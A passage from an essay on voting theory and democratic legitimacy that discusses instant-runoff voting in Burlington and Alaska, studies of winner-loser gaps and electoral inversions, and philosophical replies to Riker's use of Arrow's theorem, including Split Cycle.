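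But repeal did not meet that objection. Burlington went back to plurality voting, with a runoff if nobody reached 40%. In 2009, Wright had just 37% of the votes even when only three candidates remained. On the same rankings, the restored rule would have sent him and Kiss to a runoff, which Kiss would have won.

In 2011, voters rejected a proposal to raise the threshold to 50%, which opponents called a backdoor return to IRV. The city later restored IRV, so Montroll's defeat did not permanently discredit the rule.

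### Alaska

Alaskans adopted IRV and open primaries together in 2020. A repeal measure failed narrowly in 2024 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). Another failed by 54% to 46% in November 2026, according to *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026). Huang writes for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, but the state's unofficial count ten days after the election was almost the same.

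The 2026 measure would also have brought back party primaries and abolished some rules on disclosing political donors, so the vote did not measure support for IRV alone. The measure's backers were mainly Republicans (Stone, 2026, *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*). Opponents of the system, including President Donald Trump, called it confusing (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries*). *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) adds the complaints that little-known candidates could advance from the primary with minimal support and that politicians could manipulate the field. The Senate ballot that year listed two men named Dan Sullivan, one of them the incumbent.

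None of these complaints is about Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner who lost in August 2022. Voters elsewhere opposed IRV for similar reasons. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) cites exit polls from states that rejected it in 2024, where voters thought it was complicated and disliked the out-of-state money behind it.

Academics did object to Begich's defeat. In November 2022, the law professor Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin argued in the *Washington Post* that Alaska's system was flawed but easy to fix. They believe majority rule requires electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Repealing the system would not have elected Begich, since Mary Peltola would also have won under plurality. However, a party primary might have left her with only one Republican opponent.

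IRV's supporters replied that Peltola was the right winner. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* that voters whose favourite is still a major contender need not have a say in the choice between the other two. They compare this to a party primary, in which outsiders have no vote. If the count leaves out everyone who ranked Sarah Palin first, Peltola beats Begich by about 22,000 votes. But IRV's order of elimination determines who counts as a major contender, so the argument partly assumes what it defends. It also leaves out some 34,000 Palin supporters who ranked Begich second, the voters with most reason to object to the result.

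Begich has since won the House seat under the same rule and kept it in 2026 with 51% after transfers. Losers may find a rule easier to accept if they can expect to win under it later, although many Republicans still backed repeal.

### When the early leader loses

Voters may care more about whether the first-choice leader loses than about whether a Condorcet winner does. In Burlington, Wright led on first choices but lost, while in Alaska, Peltola led and won. Two cases are weak evidence, but an experiment also supports this idea. *Come‐from‐behind victories under ranked‐choice voting and runoff* (Cerrone and McClintock, 2023) found that American voters were significantly less satisfied with an IRV election when the winner had come from behind.

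Cerrone and McClintock's *Ranked-Choice Voting, Runoff, and Democracy* adds that such victories caused much more dissatisfaction under IRV than in a separate runoff. Respondents did not mind a plurality winner who lacked a majority. The researchers attribute this to a preference for the familiar. Burlington's voters had had little time to get used to IRV. The city had used it for only two mayoral elections, according to Richie's *Lessons from Burlington* (2010).

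The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and may not be typical voters. But if the result holds more widely, people can readily accept plurality even though it elects the Condorcet winner less often than IRV does.

### The gap between winners and losers

Any rule leaves some voters on the losing side, and they tend to be less satisfied with democracy. In *The development of the winner-loser gap*, Dawson (2026) combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024 on how satisfied people were with the way democracy worked in their country. Dawson counted respondents as winners if they supported a party or candidate that helped form the government. The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers almost doubled over the period, mainly because losers became less satisfied.

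Dawson considers whether losing may matter more because governments face weaker limits on what they can do to their opponents, or because people have come to dislike the other side more. The analysis links much of the growth to declining democratic institutions, but not to polarization. This evidence is only suggestive, because much else in a country can change at the same time as its institutions and polarization.

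Losing may not cause the gap. Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy*, used surveys from the Netherlands, Norway and Iceland that were under way when new governments were announced. Who would govern had been very unclear until then. Learning whether their party was in government made no measurable difference to people's satisfaction. The study tested only the effect of the announcement, not of the election or of several years under a hostile government. But in Sweden, the gap stayed much the same over a four-year electoral cycle, according to *The dynamics of the winner–loser gap in satisfaction with democracy*. Both findings would make sense if supporters of governing parties were already more contented people.

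*Losers' dissent* (2025) reports that losing an election lowers satisfaction more among people with stronger populist attitudes. They tend to treat a defeat as evidence that the system does not work. In this research, populists are roughly people who see politics as a struggle between ordinary citizens and a corrupt elite. Riker used the word differently.

These studies measure satisfaction, and a dissatisfied loser may still accept the result. They also do not separate ordinary defeats from those that another rule would have reversed.

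### Presidents who lost the popular vote

An electoral inversion is an election in which the side with the most votes loses. Friedman (2024), in *Rule of the Fewer*, counted 53 in 28 democracies since 1900, or about 8% of elections. Inversions are a useful test because ordinary voters notice this kind of disagreement between rules.

Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Electoral Inversions on Democratic Legitimacy*, asked Americans in early 2020 to imagine that year's presidential election. Every respondent read about a candidate who had won the electoral college. The researchers randomly varied the candidate's party and whether the candidate had won or lost the popular vote. Respondents then rated whether the winner was rightful, the presidency legitimate and the victory fair, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

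They ran the experiment with 3,395 people from the polling company YouGov and 7,749 from the survey platform Lucid. The table shows the effects on that scale among people who identified with or leaned towards a party:

| Sample | Group | Winner lost the popular vote by one point instead of winning it by one | Winner came from respondent's own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | All | −0.48 | +0.42 |
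| YouGov | Democrats | −0.87 | +0.49 |
| YouGov | Republicans | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| Lucid | All | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| Lucid | Democrats | −0.49 | +0.31 |
| Lucid | Republicans | −0.11 | +0.17 |

Overall, the popular vote mattered slightly more than partisanship. In the YouGov sample, a winner's loss of the popular vote cut the share of people who called that winner rightful by 19 percentage points. Losing it by three or five points lowered the share hardly any more than losing it by one.

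Nearly all the effect came from Democrats, who penalized a Democratic winner as much as a Republican one, so they were not objecting only when their own party lost. But Democrats had lost the 2000 and 2016 elections despite winning the popular vote, and those who knew more about politics reacted more strongly. Carey and colleagues suggest that people may learn to object to inversions from experience and from their party's leaders. If so, the defeat of a Condorcet winner may do little to reduce voters' acceptance of the result unless a party publicly objects.

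An inversion also makes a result less acceptable without making most people reject it. The average rating of inversion winners in the YouGov sample was 2.85, above the midpoint of 2.5. In a Gallup poll that the researchers cite, 84% of Americans accepted Trump as the legitimate president after the real inversion of 2016.

### Real inversions in Canada and the United States

Friedman studied real inversions using surveys of the same people before and after an election. In Canada in 2019 and 2021, the Conservatives won the most votes, but the Liberals won more seats and stayed in government. Conservative voters' satisfaction with democracy fell by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale both times. Among supporters of the other losing parties, it fell by 0.11 and 0.15 points. Liberal voters' satisfaction hardly changed.

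Friedman also compared these elections with five earlier ones, controlling for factors such as age, income and initial satisfaction. Voters whose party had won the popular vote but lost the election had a 31% chance of becoming less satisfied, compared with 23% for other losers. The difference is modest and might reflect other Conservative grievances, since the party lost both inversions to the same prime minister.

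The American results fit the theory less well. Friedman compared changes in voters' confidence in the electoral process in 2016 with those in 2008 and 2012. The gap between the winners' change and the losers' was 1.6 times as large in 2016, mainly because Trump's voters gained more confidence than earlier winners had. Their score rose by 2.5 points on Friedman's index, compared with 1.5 for Obama's voters in the earlier elections. Clinton's voters lost 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for losing voters in 2008 and 2012.

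Clinton's voters may have been unhappy because they believed the most popular candidate should win, but that belief doesn't explain why Trump's voters were so pleased. Trump had told his supporters before the election that it was rigged, so their confidence may have started lower and had more room to rise when he won.

To test whether strong feelings about Trump explained the wider gap, Friedman looked at voters who had only a weak preference between the candidates. Among them, the gap in confidence in the process was still larger in 2016 than before, but the gap in general support for the political system was not. The data include only one inversion, so its effect is hard to separate from Trump's.

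### Claims of fraud

Losers can also reject a result even when the rules agree on the winner. In 2020, Joe Biden won both the popular vote and the electoral college, but Trump claimed that the election had been stolen. Carey and colleagues note that before the election, Trump's supporters and opponents were about equally confident that officials would count the votes as intended, and a partisan gap opened only afterwards.

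None of these studies measured the effects of fraud claims and inversions on the same scale, so we cannot say precisely which does more damage. But acceptance of the winner can fall seriously even when the voting rules agree, as it did after the 2020 election.

### Reactions to a majority cycle

No published study appears to examine how the public reacts to a majority cycle. Researchers could have studied reactions to the cycles in Minneapolis and Oakland, but in Oakland it would have been hard to separate these from anger about the counting error that first put the wrong candidate in office.

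Research on inversions only partly shows how voters would react to a cycle. After an inversion, anyone can compare two vote totals, and one defeated candidate has an obvious grievance. A cycle is harder to explain, and every candidate would have lost to another head-to-head. Voters might accept the winner more easily because no rival has a clearly better claim, or they might conclude, like Riker, that the result was arbitrary. An experiment could test this by telling some respondents that the winner would have lost to one particular rival, and others that every candidate would have lost to another.

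## Whether democratic legitimacy needs a coherent popular will

Research on whether voters accept election winners cannot answer the philosophical question Riker raised, because voters can accept a winner who has no right to govern or reject one who does. If Riker was right that cycles and manipulation are common, the cycles would not undermine most of the rival theories of legitimacy that philosophers have proposed, because those theories don't require an election to reveal a single popular will. Manipulation would be a more serious problem for them, especially if some people had more chances to manipulate than others.

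Riker also assumed that Arrow's conditions are reasonable. If a fair election need not satisfy them, violating them is not a flaw. The two most disputed conditions are IIA and the requirement that society's ranking be transitive.

### The case for and against IIA

The main argument for IIA in elections concerns candidates who split a vote. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, compare two elections:

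| Share of voters | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red > Purple > Blue | Red > Purple > Blue |
| 25% | Purple > Red > Blue | Purple > Red > Blue |
| 30% | Blue > Purple > Red | Purple > Red > Blue |

Purple should clearly win the second election, with 55% of first choices and nobody ranking her last. In both elections, 55% of voters prefer Purple to Red. The elections differ only in where the last group ranks Blue, who has no serious claim to win either one. Yet plurality, the two-round system and IRV all elect Red in the first election. A rule that satisfied IIA could not rank Purple above Red in one election and below Red in the other.

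One argument against IIA is that it discards information about how strongly people feel. Take an example from Mackie:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 51 | A > B > C |
| 35 | B > C > A |
| 14 | C > B > A |

A beats B by 51 to 49, but 49 voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count elects B, by 135 points to A's 102. Supporters of the Borda count think the rankings contain some evidence that A's opponents care more about this choice than A's supporters do, and IIA forbids using this evidence. However, the evidence is poor, because in the reception drinks example, adding four more kinds of alcohol to the list changed the Borda winner although nobody felt any differently about beer or coffee.

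Mackie also denies that IIA has any intuitive appeal. He cites experiments in which Todd Davies and colleagues showed people sets of rankings and asked which option the group should choose, without mentioning a voting rule. Almost everyone gave answers that violated IIA. This result is a good reply to anyone who thinks IIA is obviously right, and much of the fame of Arrow's theorem comes from the impression that all its conditions are obviously right. The result is weaker evidence that IIA is wrong, since people who violate it without noticing might still object if they saw Purple lose because Blue ran.

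### Choosing a winner without a ranking

Arrow later argued for transitivity on the grounds that the outcome should not depend on the path by which a group reaches it. Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973 by imagining a group that draws up a shortlist before making its final choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with Condorcet's three voters, the winner depends on which pairs the group compares for the shortlist, just as it depended on the order of the votes. A transitive social ranking would prevent this.

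But an election only has to fill an office, not rank every candidate, so it seems enough to require that at least one candidate remain undefeated.

Unfortunately, relaxing transitivity while keeping IIA does not get us far, as a result that Blau and Deb proved in 1977 makes clear. Suppose there are five candidates and five equal groups of voters:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C > D > E |
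| 2 | B > C > D > E > A |
| 3 | C > D > E > A > B |
| 4 | D > E > A > B > C |
| 5 | E > A > B > C > D |

Four of the five groups prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, four prefer C to D, four prefer D to E, and four prefer E to A. If the rule satisfies IIA and treats all voters and all candidates alike, an 80% majority must be enough to defeat a candidate either always or never. If it were always enough, all five candidates would lose here. So it is never enough, even in elections without a cycle, and any fifth of the electorate can stop one candidate from defeating another. With more candidates, even smaller groups can do this.

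Weakening IIA while keeping a transitive ranking also causes a problem, because it can give a single voter a veto. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, the philosophers Holliday and Pacuit (2021) cite a 1987 theorem by Nick Baigent about rules under which a change in voters' opinions of C can cancel A's ranking above B but never reverse it. If there are at least four candidates and such a rule respects unanimity and always gives a transitive ranking, then there is some voter whose preference for one candidate over another always prevents the second from defeating the first. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that both IIA and the requirement of a transitive ranking have to be relaxed.

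### Coherent IIA and Split Cycle

Their objection to IIA doesn't depend on strength of preference. Suppose three voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and A > C > B. A beats both rivals, so A clearly defeats B. Now the third voter swaps A and C, which produces Condorcet's cycle without changing anyone's preference between A and B. The three candidates' positions are now symmetrical, so if A still defeats B, then B must defeat C and C must defeat A, leaving no winner. The same two-thirds majority for A over B is therefore enough for a defeat in the first case but not in the second.

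This example also counts against a defence of IIA by the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Penn. They proved that IIA is equivalent to a simpler condition: if one voter swaps two neighbouring candidates, society's ranking may change only for those two. The condition stops sounding reasonable when the swap creates a cycle involving a third candidate. Patty and Penn themselves find IIA compelling for decisions that combine several criteria, but not for elections.

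Holliday and Pacuit replace IIA with a weaker condition, Coherent IIA. Suppose A defeats B in one election. In a second election, every voter ranks A against B the same way, and the only differences are that some other candidates are absent, or some majorities between other pairs are smaller or gone. These changes cannot create or strengthen a cycle, so Coherent IIA requires that A still defeat B.

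They then propose a voting rule, Split Cycle, that satisfies this condition. It works in two steps:

1. In every majority cycle, find the win or wins with the smallest margin.
2. Discard all of these wins. Every remaining win counts as a defeat, and an undefeated candidate is elected.

An example from Foley and Maskin shows how this works with 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | A > B > C |
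| 34 | B > C > A |
| 31 | C > A > B |

A beats B by 66 to 34, a margin of 32. B beats C by 69 to 31, a margin of 38. C beats A by 65 to 35, a margin of 30. C's win over A has the smallest margin in the cycle, so Split Cycle discards it. A still defeats B, and B still defeats C, but nobody defeats A, so A is elected. The defeats are not transitive, since A does not defeat C, but the office can still be filled.

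Split Cycle always leaves at least one candidate undefeated. If every candidate were defeated, we could trace a chain from each candidate to one who defeated them until the chain formed a cycle. This is impossible because Split Cycle discards the smallest win in every cycle. If two or more candidates remain undefeated, the rule needs a tie-break. A Condorcet winner is in no cycle and so wins outright.

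In the example, Split Cycle violates Arrow's IIA. If B withdrew, C would beat A by 65 to 35, although no voter had changed their mind about either. B is therefore a spoiler in the usual sense. Holliday and Pacuit promise only that if a candidate would win without B, and a majority prefers that candidate to B, the two cannot both lose if B enters. C lacks this protection because a majority prefers B to C. In Foley and Maskin's first election, Purple is protected against Blue because a majority prefers Purple.

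Maskin has proposed a different way to weaken IIA. His modified condition allows society's ranking of A and B to change if some voter moves another candidate into or out of a position between them on the ballot. The Borda count satisfies this condition. Holliday and Pacuit reply that the condition doesn't prevent spoilers. Suppose three voters prefer A to C and two prefer C to A, so A wins. Then B enters, and the three rank A > C > B while the two rank C > B > A. C now wins the Borda count by 7 points to A's 6, although B comes last with 2.

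Coherent IIA is a good answer to the charge that no fair election is possible, but it does not single out one rule as the fair one. Holliday and Pacuit proved that among the rules that satisfy Coherent IIA and five other conditions, Split Cycle declares the most defeats. The other conditions are mostly uncontroversial, such as treating all voters equally and all candidates equally, but a supporter of the Borda count would reject Coherent IIA itself. In the example with 100 voters, Black's procedure would elect B, who has 203 Borda points to A's 201 on a scale of 3, 2 and 1. Whichever rule the voters use, at least 65 of the 100 would prefer some other candidate to the winner.

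### A fair election with no popular will

Riker's critics mostly replied that such cycles are rare. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow’s Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that their frequency is irrelevant to whether populism in Riker's sense is correct. A populist in this sense believes that an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. This is a claim about what legitimacy requires, so one can test it with an imaginary case, however improbable.

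In a hypothetical election, a left-wing candidate A, a moderate B and a right-wing candidate C are running. Everyone votes, the count is honest, the campaigns are fair, and voters are sincere, well informed and reasonable. A third of them rank A > B > C, a third rank B > C > A, and a third rank C > A > B. The last group is odd because it ranks the moderate last, but surveys always find some people like this. B wins under a fair rule.

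Suppose B wins an election in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If the people's will is whatever a majority prefers, the populist has to conclude that B's victory is illegitimate, as a victory for A or C would have been. But nobody has done anything wrong and no institution has failed, and most people would surely think that B may take office. If so, legitimacy depends on how the election was run and whether people respected democratic norms, and doesn't require a coherent popular will.

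The populist could answer that principles of legitimacy apply only to realistic electorates. Ingham replies that people most need democracy when they disagree deeply, so it would be strange for its principles to stop applying because people disagree in too many ways.

Another way to avoid the problem is to define the popular will differently. Requiring a larger majority does not help much, because even if the people prefer one candidate to another only when at least three-quarters of voters do, four candidates are enough to produce the same problem. Defining the popular will by the Borda count does help, because some candidate always has the highest score. But the people could then stop preferring A to B even though no voter had changed their mind about A and B. Ingham doubts that anybody means this by the will of the people.

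His objection again applies IIA, this time to the concept of a popular preference instead of a voting rule. IIA is more convincing here because a statement that the people prefer A to B seems to be only about their attitudes to A and B, whereas a voting rule has to produce a winner and may need extra information to do it.

As a compromise, the populist could say that the people reject a candidate only when some rival defeats that candidate under Split Cycle. Changes of mind about C could then suspend the judgment that the people prefer A to B, but never reverse it. In Ingham's example, no candidate defeats another, so any of the three could legitimately win. This rescues the populist's principle, but "the will of the people" now means little more than the absence of a decisive objection, and several candidates may satisfy it at once.

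### From "another rule" to "meaningless"

A result like this depends on both the rule and the voters, so it still provides some information about the voters. Similarly, statisticians can measure inflation with several defensible price indexes, which sometimes give different rates. The choice of index then matters, but a reported rate of 8% is still informative, especially if every reasonable index gives between 7% and 9%. Riker would call the election result meaningless because another fair rule might have chosen someone else, but it would be meaningless only if it had nothing to do with what voters wanted.

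How informative an election result is depends on how far the voting rules diverge. According to Mackie, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn argued in 1986 that voting may sometimes identify a limited range of acceptable outcomes rather than a single one. But this range can be uncomfortably wide. In the 21-voter example used to illustrate the five voting rules, plurality elected a candidate whom most voters ranked last. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore has a reason to reject some common rules as unreasonable rather than treat them all as equally fair.

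Riker's premise does support the more modest conclusion that, when fair voting rules would pick different winners, the election's winner cannot claim that the people considered all the candidates and definitively rejected the others. This undermines grand claims about a mandate, but it undermines the winner's right to govern only if that right depends on such a claim.

### Votes as evidence

Coleman and Ferejohn, and the philosopher Joshua Cohen in the same year, thought that Riker had misdescribed populism by assuming that populists must define the popular will as whatever a voting rule produces. Cohen could think of no theorist who held that view. On the alternative, epistemic account, some policies or candidates serve the common good better than others, and votes are fallible evidence about which ones. Disagreement between two voting rules is then inconvenient, like disagreement between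 two imperfect tests for the same disease, but it does not show that there is no correct answer.

The best argument for this view is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose one of two candidates would serve the common good better, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of recognising which one. The majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and 99.9% of the time with 1,001. Later research extended the idea to more than two options. Mackie cites work by Peyton Young showing that the Borda count is very good at picking the right option under similar assumptions, and by Christian List and Robert Goodin showing that even plurality does fairly well.

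As Ingham objects, majorities' judgments about the common good can form a cycle just as easily as their preferences can, but a cycle doesn't necessarily make those judgments worthless as evidence. In an example of Mackie's, 49 voters rank Z > X > Y, 49 rank Y > Z > X and one ranks X > Y > Z. X beats Y by 50 to 49, Y beats Z by 50 to 49, and Z beats X by 98 to 1. If these rankings are competent judgments about who would govern best, they are strong evidence against X despite the cycle.

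Manipulation is a more serious problem, because insincere votes do not express voters' judgments. The jury theorem's assumptions are also demanding. If each voter's chance of being right is 45%, the majority in an electorate of 1,001 is almost always wrong. If voters get their information from the same few sources, their errors are not independent, and a large electorate may be little more likely to be right than a small one.

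Mackie has a different objection. Even if most voters were reasonable but mistaken, we would not want a voting rule that detected their mistake and overruled them, since disagreement about who is mistaken is the reason people are voting. This suggests that we hope elections produce correct decisions, but the winner's right to govern doesn't depend on their being correct.

### An equal say

Legitimacy could instead come from the fairness of the procedure. People who disagree about what to do still need a common decision, and each can object to letting anyone else's opinion count for more than their own. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Mackie cites, argues that a democratic voting rule gives every person's view the greatest weight compatible with an equal weight for everyone else's. On this account, losers should accept the result because they had the same say as the winners. They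 have no complaint just because there is a cycle or another fair rule exists, provided that nobody chose the rule in order to defeat them.

But drawing one ballot at random treats everyone equally too. Mackie illustrates what is missing with a plurality election in which two leading candidates are almost tied and two fringe candidates have a handful of votes each. If a counting error gives the victory to the wrong leading candidate, people will be disappointed, but they will be outraged if it gives the victory to a fringe candidate. The procedure went wrong in both cases, so the difference in reaction must come from how well the result fits what voters wanted.

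Mackie concludes that a democratic rule needs both equality and what he calls centrality, which means choosing something as close as possible to what most people want. Centrality is less demanding than requiring a unique popular will, because several candidates may be central, and a cycle among them does little harm. But if cycles regularly let extreme candidates win, he would not consider a fair procedure enough.

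Manipulation threatens this account differently from cycles, because it can give some people more influence than others. A chair who arranges the order of votes to get a favourite result has far more influence than the other members, even though each member has one vote. Well-funded groups gain a similar advantage if only they can organise insincere voting. The objection is much weaker if anybody can propose an amendment and all voters are equally able to vote strategically. The British differences in strategic voting by age and income would therefore trouble a proceduralist, though much less than the larger differences in turnout.

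### Losing today and winning tomorrow

Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles are good for democracy. If one group is a permanent majority, everyone else has little reason to respect the system. In a society with cycles, any majority can break up, so the losers can hope to win later. Suppose three people divide a dollar by majority vote, and Ann and Ben agree to take 50 cents each. Carla, who gets nothing, can offer Ben 60 cents and keep 40. Ann can then make Carla a better offer.

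Miller thought cycles were likely in pluralist societies, where people belong to many overlapping groups and an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. He added that losers could hope to win later on the same issue, even if nobody changed their mind.

Mackie replies with a dilemma. If cycles allow any minority to win eventually, they also allow extreme policies that most people oppose, and such arbitrary results would threaten the system more than a minority's permanent defeat would. If cycles move only among fairly central policies, as Miller's own work on the uncovered set suggests, then extreme minorities never get their way and so gain little from cycles.

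This dilemma applies only partly to the dollar example, because the minority there is whoever is currently left out, not people with extreme views. But the example also shows that the protection is weak, because the coalition that now includes Carla can later exclude her. She might reasonably prefer a constitutional right to a minimum share.

Majorities can also change without any cycle. If five voters' preferred policies are arranged like the dots on the five-side of a die, the central voter can form a majority with any two of the others, making six possible coalitions, yet the central policy still beats every alternative. Parties also lose office because of recessions, scandals and changes in opinion. Since ballots show very few cycles, these other causes must be the main reasons why losing parties can expect to win again.

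### Giving reasons

Patty and Penn connect a decision's legitimacy with the reasons for it. When every option loses to some other, officials cannot justify their choice by saying it beats all the alternatives, but they can still explain it using a principle they apply consistently. On this view, Arrow's theorem is a reason governments owe citizens explanations, since citizens' preferences alone do not settle what to do.

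This account suits courts, committees and legislatures, which can publish reasons, better than it suits elections. Millions of voters have different reasons, and the ballot records none of them. An election authority can explain why the law uses a particular rule and how that rule produced the winner, but that explanation again relies on fair procedure. Officials might also have equally good reasons for each option in a cycle. An explanation may then show that the choice was permissible without showing why an official with different priorities should not have chosen differently.

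### Whether Riker's own standard survives

Riker proposed a deliberately modest alternative to all these theories, in which elections need not express anything, provided that voters can remove officials. He accepted that this veto would be "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse". The best defence of his view is that it requires little of voters, and that even an unreliable threat of removal may discourage officials from becoming tyrants.

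However, Riker's argument also counts against this standard. Suppose A is the incumbent and the 100 voters in the Split Cycle example hold the preferences given there. If B is the only challenger, A stays in office by 66 votes to 34. If C is the only challenger, A loses by 65 to 35. A's record and the voters' opinions are the same in both cases, so whether A stays in office depends on who the challenger is. If cycles and manipulation were as common as Riker believed, removing an incumbent would be as arbitrary as any other election result.

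The threat of removal influences elected officials only if their conduct affects the risk. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, illustrates this with an absurd voting rule. After the votes come in, election officials roll 100 dice, and the incumbent loses only if a challenger has a majority and every die shows a six. Voters could remove the incumbent under this rule, which is all that Riker explicitly requires, but the chance is too small for any sensible politician to worry about.

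One could strengthen the standard by requiring that any majority be able to guarantee an official's removal if its members act together. Ingham thinks this is still too weak, because a country could meet it even if its citizens had no influence over policy. Suppose anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do. They all favour the same policies, which everyone else opposes, and they care more about those policies than about winning. Voters can remove any official, but can only elect a replacement with the same views.

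To explain what is wrong there, Riker would have to say that policy ignores what the citizens want, but he rejected the idea of "what the citizens want." A defender of Riker could limit the standard to cases in which nearly everyone agrees, such as opposition to an official who steals or jails critics. Under plurality, a large majority against the incumbent may still split its votes among several challengers and lose, but under a better rule it would usually prevail. This narrower standard is sensible, but anyone who accepts it concedes that elections can sometimes reveal what the people want. Riker would then need evidence that they usually cannot.

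### Control over those who govern

Ingham argues that cycles are a greater difficulty for representation than for more direct forms of popular rule, whereas Riker thought his argument supported electing representatives. Ingham is concerned, like republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit, with whether citizens control the power that the state has over them. Slaves who could choose their masters would still be slaves, and citizens can likewise elect their representatives without controlling that power.

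He compares citizens to a passenger in a taxi. The driver controls the car directly, while the passenger controls where it goes only if the driver would have gone somewhere else had the passenger wanted to. If the passenger's wishes form a cycle, it is hard to say what this control would mean. A driver with inconsistent wishes still controls the car, although it may go in circles.

Citizens who vote on laws themselves have control whatever their preferences, because a majority can pass or block any law before them. Citizens who elect representatives have control only if policy responds to what they want. When no policy beats all the others in a majority vote, any account of how a government should respond must treat some citizens unequally, sometimes reject a policy that everybody prefers to the one chosen, or sometimes switch from one policy to another just after the first has gained support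 against the second.

This is a strong objection to Riker, who wanted to keep elections while giving up the idea of responding to voters' wishes. It is less persuasive as an argument for direct democracy. The council that went from modest spending increases to deep cuts through a series of votes controlled every decision, and all three members disliked the outcome. Ingham acknowledges that cycles may make direct control less attractive, even though the idea remains intelligible. Direct control also requires a say over which proposals come to a vote, and a large public cannot easily share that power equally.

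Representation also does not need a government that can identify one best policy in every situation. Two candidates who want to win have little reason to offer covered policies such as the council's deep cuts. If citizens' opinions changed enough, the policies worth offering would change too. Citizens therefore have some control over the range of policies, even if the voting rule or the choice of candidates determines which one they get. In Ingham's class-ruled country, citizens lack even this control because no candidate is willing to change position to win.
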